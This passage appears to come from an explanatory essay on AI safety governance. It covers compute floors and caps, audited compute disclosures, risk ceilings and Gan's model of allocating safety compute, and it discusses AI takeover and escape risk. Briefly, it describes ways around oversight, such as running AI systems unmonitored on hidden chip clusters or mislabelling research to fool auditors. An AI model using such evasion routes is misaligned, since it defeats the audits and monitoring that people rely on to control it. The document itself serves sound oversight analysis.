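To stop companies from relabelling capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project wants them to publish the code and results of everything that counts towards the floor. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every rival. But a company that has to publish its experiments won't want to run them on its latest production code, so it may learn less about the systems that matter. Auditors could allow exceptions, but that would make the rule less simple.

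The floor for customers has a different loophole. A company could sell an outside firm access to its models, have that firm use them to produce training data, and then buy the data. To close the loophole, companies would have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on what their customers type.

Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capability research instead. In their example, the cap cuts that research from 66% to 20% of compute. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to programs that screen for misuse, and 7 to other research, including safety. A company could obey the cap by giving all 46 points to customers, so the cap slows capability research without setting a safety budget. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI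 takeover and should be used to negotiate something more durable.

### Checking where the compute went

Floors and caps both depend on records of how a company uses its chips. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, verified compute allocation disclosure, a company converts its use of different chips into a common unit, then uses its logs to sort every job into one of two categories, capability research and everything else. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

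Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company classed as something other than capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute was really capability research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only a hundredth was, a single report would include one about 26% of the time, though a year of reports would almost certainly include one. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capability research, which is hard when the company supplies the description.

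Sampling also misses computers the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore separates checking that the visible compute does what the company reports from checking that no other compute exists. Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI needs both checks, including rules that never mention compute. For example, a company required to monitor its AI systems could run them unmonitored on a hidden cluster of chips.

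Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to internal controls and independent audits. As Gan points out, the accord does not specify how much compute they must devote to safety research.

### Ceilings on risk

A risk ceiling limits the probability that a company will cause a catastrophe in a given period. The company can stay below the ceiling by doing more safety research, using a safer but less efficient design, or slowing down. It therefore has a reason to look for the cheapest way to comply, which it wouldn't have if it only had to spend a fixed share on safety.

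The AI Futures Project gives an example limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the risk, and a weighted average of their estimates would decide whether the company could continue. The 1% is based on the project's judgement that, at full speed, development would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. The project thinks good regulation might cut that chance to around 40% without letting China get ahead. Spread over three leading companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month.

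That arithmetic depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk of causing a takeover every month for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing one. If the rule slowed them enough to extend the period to 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a 60% chance. A cap on the total risk would avoid this, but assessors would have to forecast the whole period instead of the next month.

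A 1% risk per month is also very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times as high, and the accident would be far worse. The AI Futures Project draws the same comparison and still thinks companies might find it extremely hard to get the risk down to 1%.

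Once someone has chosen the risk ceiling, the budget no longer depends on V. Cutting a 10% risk to 1% costs $23 billion on the earlier curve A and $9 billion on curve B. Cutting it to 0.1% costs $46 billion on curve A and $99 billion on curve B. But choosing between those ceilings requires deciding whether the extra safety is worth the extra money, and that depends on V.

The assessors are the weak part of the scheme. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement under pressure from companies, so they might approve dangerous projects and could favour some companies over others. A test applied only when a company releases a model would also not address the risk that someone steals it first.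 Westover would restrict research compute now and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the other side in a November 2026 essay, proposing that governments should be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that governments need this power, since the alternative is to trust the companies, but would rather rely on compute caps. Caps seem the better choice for the next year or two, because an auditor can count chips today but can't yet measure a 1% risk. However, caps give a company no credit for finding a much safer way to work.

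### Spending until another dollar no longer pays

The expected value rule is to stop spending when another dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss, and it has a well-known version in information security. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found that for two broad families of risk curves, the most a firm should spend to protect a set of data is 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing.

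Curves shaped like curve A show where the 37% comes from. For the $1 trillion company in the earlier example, a 10% risk of losing everything is an expected loss of $100 billion.

| Spending that halves the remaining risk | Best budget | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $69 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $25.5 billion | $36.8 billion | 37% |
| $6.9 billion | $23 billion | 23% |
| $0.69 billion | $4.6 billion | 5% |

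The rule sets no budget for very unproductive safety work, which isn't worth buying, and a small one for very productive work, because a little is enough. The budget peaks in between, at 1/e of the expected loss, or at a quarter for curves shaped like curve B. A company that wants a small budget could therefore game the rule by arguing either that safety research achieves nothing or that it works extremely well, and with little data on either side, a regulator would struggle to refute it.

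The bound holds as long as later dollars never remove a larger fraction of the remaining risk than earlier ones did. Safety work may break this condition. Suppose a $90 billion system would remove the company's whole risk and nothing cheaper would help at all. The system would be worth buying even though it costs 90% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assumed a risk-neutral firm, so they excluded catastrophic losses.

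The bound also doesn't help much with society's budget, since 37% of an $8 quadrillion expected loss is still far more than the world could spend. But it does rule out an argument that a company's safety team might make, that a $100 billion expected loss justifies spending nearly $100 billion. On any ordinary curve, the company's own interests justify spending at most $37 billion.

### Gross disproportion

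British safety law deliberately favours safety. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a fatal rockfall in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The employer has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Britain's safety regulator has never fixed a single ratio, but it has mentioned costs of two to ten times the benefit in its guidance, with the higher figures for the greater risks.

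Suppose a measure costs an AI company $500 million and lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive by one in a billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected benefit is $80 million. The measure costs about six times its benefit, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the company would have to adopt it under a rule that requires safety measures costing up to ten times their benefit.

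A factor of ten has the same effect on the budget as making V ten times larger. It raises society's best budget from $136 billion to $159 billion on curve A, and from $2.8 trillion to $8.9 trillion on curve B. For a company, the bigger change is that the test counts everyone at risk. A $1 trillion company that would have spent $23 billion on curve A to protect its own value now has to spend $159 billion.

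Engineers apply this test to known measures, such as a guard rail or a second valve, whose effects they can judge from decades of accident records. For AI, few measures are known and their effects are guesses, so arguing over whether a measure costs eight or twelve times its benefit would be meaningless. A company could also avoid a useful $10 million measure by proposing it only as part of a $2 billion package that achieves nothing more, then showing that the package's cost is disproportionate. To prevent this, the regulator must be able to split packages and propose its own measures.

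The test sets no limit for someone who counts 10^16 future lives. A $100 billion measure would then pass if it lowered the risk by one in 10 trillion. A regulator who uses the test must first decide whose lives to count.

### Gan's model of a company's compute

The rules so far set how much a company should spend. Gan's model is about where the compute for safety should come from and when the company should use it. It covers the same 18 months as the AI Futures Project's example. At "full speed", customers get 45% of the compute, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Total compute doubles every six months, and more capable models also do research faster, so most of the progress comes near the end.

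The danger in any month is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the risk of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, since each month gives it more chances to escape control. The risk of each step up in capability is k, since training a stronger model is dangerous however slowly a company does it. Both h and k grow as models get more capable. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each addition of about 0.69 to S halves all later risk.

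Under the formula, slowing down can lower the risk because S has more time to grow, or raise it because h applies for more months.

At the 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from watching the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5% to 25% therefore speeds up learning by only 62%.

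These inputs are judgements, many of them from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from the example's 75% to its 40%, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The starting shares, the split between the two kinds of risk and the returns to safety compute are also assumptions.

### Who should give up the compute, and when

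Taking compute from customers reduces their service during the 18 months without delaying better models. Taking it from capability research delays better models by 0.11 months for each percentage point, which gives safety knowledge the same extra time to grow. In the baseline scenario, a point taken from capability research therefore removes 25% more risk than a point taken from customers.

Whether that is worth the delay depends on what happens after the 18 months, when the company no longer needs compute for capability research. The table gives the risk reduction per unit of service customers lose.

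| Source of extra safety compute | All the freed compute can serve customers | None of it can |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

If customers can use the freed compute, finishing late harms them a lot, and taking the safety compute from them now does less harm. Otherwise, a delay harms them little, and capability research should give up compute as well. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

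This threshold varies widely. Taking compute from capability research makes more sense when the safety budget is large, because customers lose more from each further unit taken from them. It also makes more sense when a company spends most of its compute on research. Above a 64% research share, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research, since at most 27% of its compute spending goes on paying customers. That conclusion is reasonable but not firm, because some of the rest goes on free users.

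The timing results are more robust. Under each of the last three plans in the table, customers lose the same amount of service, about 11.5% of what they would have had over the 18 months. None of these plans delays capability by more than a few hours.

| Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% early on, then 5% | 52% |
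| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

The best plan lowers the risk by 24 percentage points, almost seven of which come purely from spending early. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger, three-quarters of which arrives in the last three months. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early, because there is less of it and the models they would use are worse. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

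The case for early spending assumes that lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones and that a month of safety research is about as productive early as late. If safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months, the best plan might be to save more for later.

Gan uses minimax regret to choose one fixed rule for 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety research doesn't also advance capability, the rule leaves the risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best constant rule would have. In the three where it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points at the baseline budget. Learning whether safety research advances capability is therefore more valuable in this model than measuring how productive the research is.

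### When a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

Governments may want to promise both that risk will stay below a ceiling and that development won't fall far enough behind for a rival to take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan uses nearly the same model to ask when both promises can be kept. The ceiling is a combined risk of about 4.9% a month for three companies, and under the deadline no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

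Without any safety knowledge, the last and strongest model would cause a catastrophe after about eleven days on average. That risk is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. If a company spends all its compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. This is less than the 30 months the company has, which are the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

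If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises. Keeping both would require productivity of at least 57% of the assumed value (17.2/30). The true minimum is higher, because this figure leaves no compute for building the models.

Gan also gives a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops models on the original schedule, a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the research for those models takes an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the service they would have had over five years. If a regulator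 can be sure that productivity is at least the assumed value, a different plan reduces that loss to 4.1%.

If half of what the company learns from early models no longer applies to later ones, the plan fails unless safety research is more productive than Gan assumes.

The most useful result for choosing a rule is the comparison with compute floors, which fix the dates and let the risk vary, while a ceiling does the reverse. Meeting the ceiling takes 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The floors in Gan's scenario always take 12 months, but if safety research achieves nothing, they raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model without learning anything. A government will prefer floors if it fears a rival and a ceiling if it fears its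 own companies' models. In either case, it should want better evidence about whether safety research works.

### Dividing the money between three projects

A company or funder with a fixed total still has to divide it. If the projects all lower the same risk, V cancels out, and the funder only needs to compare how much risk each project removes per dollar. Suppose a funder has $50 million for three projects. One builds software that monitors AI systems for dangerous behaviour, one improves security so that models can't escape from the company's computers, and one looks for training methods that make models less likely to try to escape. The table shows how much each successive $10 million lowers the probability of catastrophe, in chances per billion. All the numbers are invented.

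| Project | First $10 million | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Security | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Training methods | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

A funder who buys the best remaining step each time would give $10 million to monitoring, $10 million to security and $30 million to training methods, for a total of 46. Funding only monitoring, which has the best first step, would achieve at most 24. Training methods get the most money even though their first step is the worst, because their returns fall slowly.

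But monitoring and security would stop some of the same escapes. Suppose monitoring would catch 60% of the escapes that security would prevent. With monitoring in place, the first step in security adds only 4, so the plan achieves 40 instead of 46. The funder should move that $10 million to the fourth step in training methods, which raises the total to 42. Projects can also depend on each other. Monitoring does little good if nobody has the authority to shut a system down. Ranking single steps would not reveal this, so it helps to compare whole packages as well.

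Now suppose the table's figures for training methods are averages. There is a one-in-four chance that the approach works and each step achieves four times the listed figure; otherwise it achieves nothing. A $10 million pilot would show whether the approach works but would not itself lower the risk. If the approach works, the funder puts the remaining $40 million into training methods and achieves 120. If it doesn't, the funder puts the money into monitoring and security and achieves 24. The average is 48, compared with 42 without the pilot.

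The pilot is worth funding because its result would change the plan. A study that could only show whether monitoring's first step was worth 11 or 13 would be a waste, since the funder would take that step either way. Pilots also take time, and if most of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month period, as in Gan's scenario, results that arrive in month 16 are nearly useless.

### When the estimates are weak

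A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. Suppose ten projects would each achieve exactly 10, and the estimates are off by about 5 in either direction. The highest estimate will be around 18 on average, almost twice the project's true value. Karnofsky's method reduces this error by adjusting weak estimates towards what is normal for similar projects. It can also change the ranking, moving a project with a high but poorly supported estimate below one with a slightly lower but much better supported estimate.

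Another common response is to spread the money across approaches, but whether this helps depends on how results grow with spending. Suppose one of two approaches will work, but no one can tell which. If quadrupling the money doubles the result, putting everything on one approach gives a 50% chance of the full result, while splitting the money evenly guarantees 71% of it, so splitting does much better on average. If results rise in proportion to the money, both plans achieve half the full result on average. Someone who cares only about the average then has no reason to split, though minimax regret would still favour it. If each approach needs most of the budget to achieve anything, an even split guarantees failure.

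Funding for small AI safety teams with good ideas seems most likely to have diminishing returns, while minimum sizes matter more for projects that need to train large models. A sensible funder might therefore back many small teams and only one or two large projects.

A good division can't make up for a total that is far too small. In the three-project example, the last $10 million lowers the risk by 6 in a billion. If each person alive is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $480 million. A government that believed these figures should therefore expand the programme before worrying about how to divide its budget.
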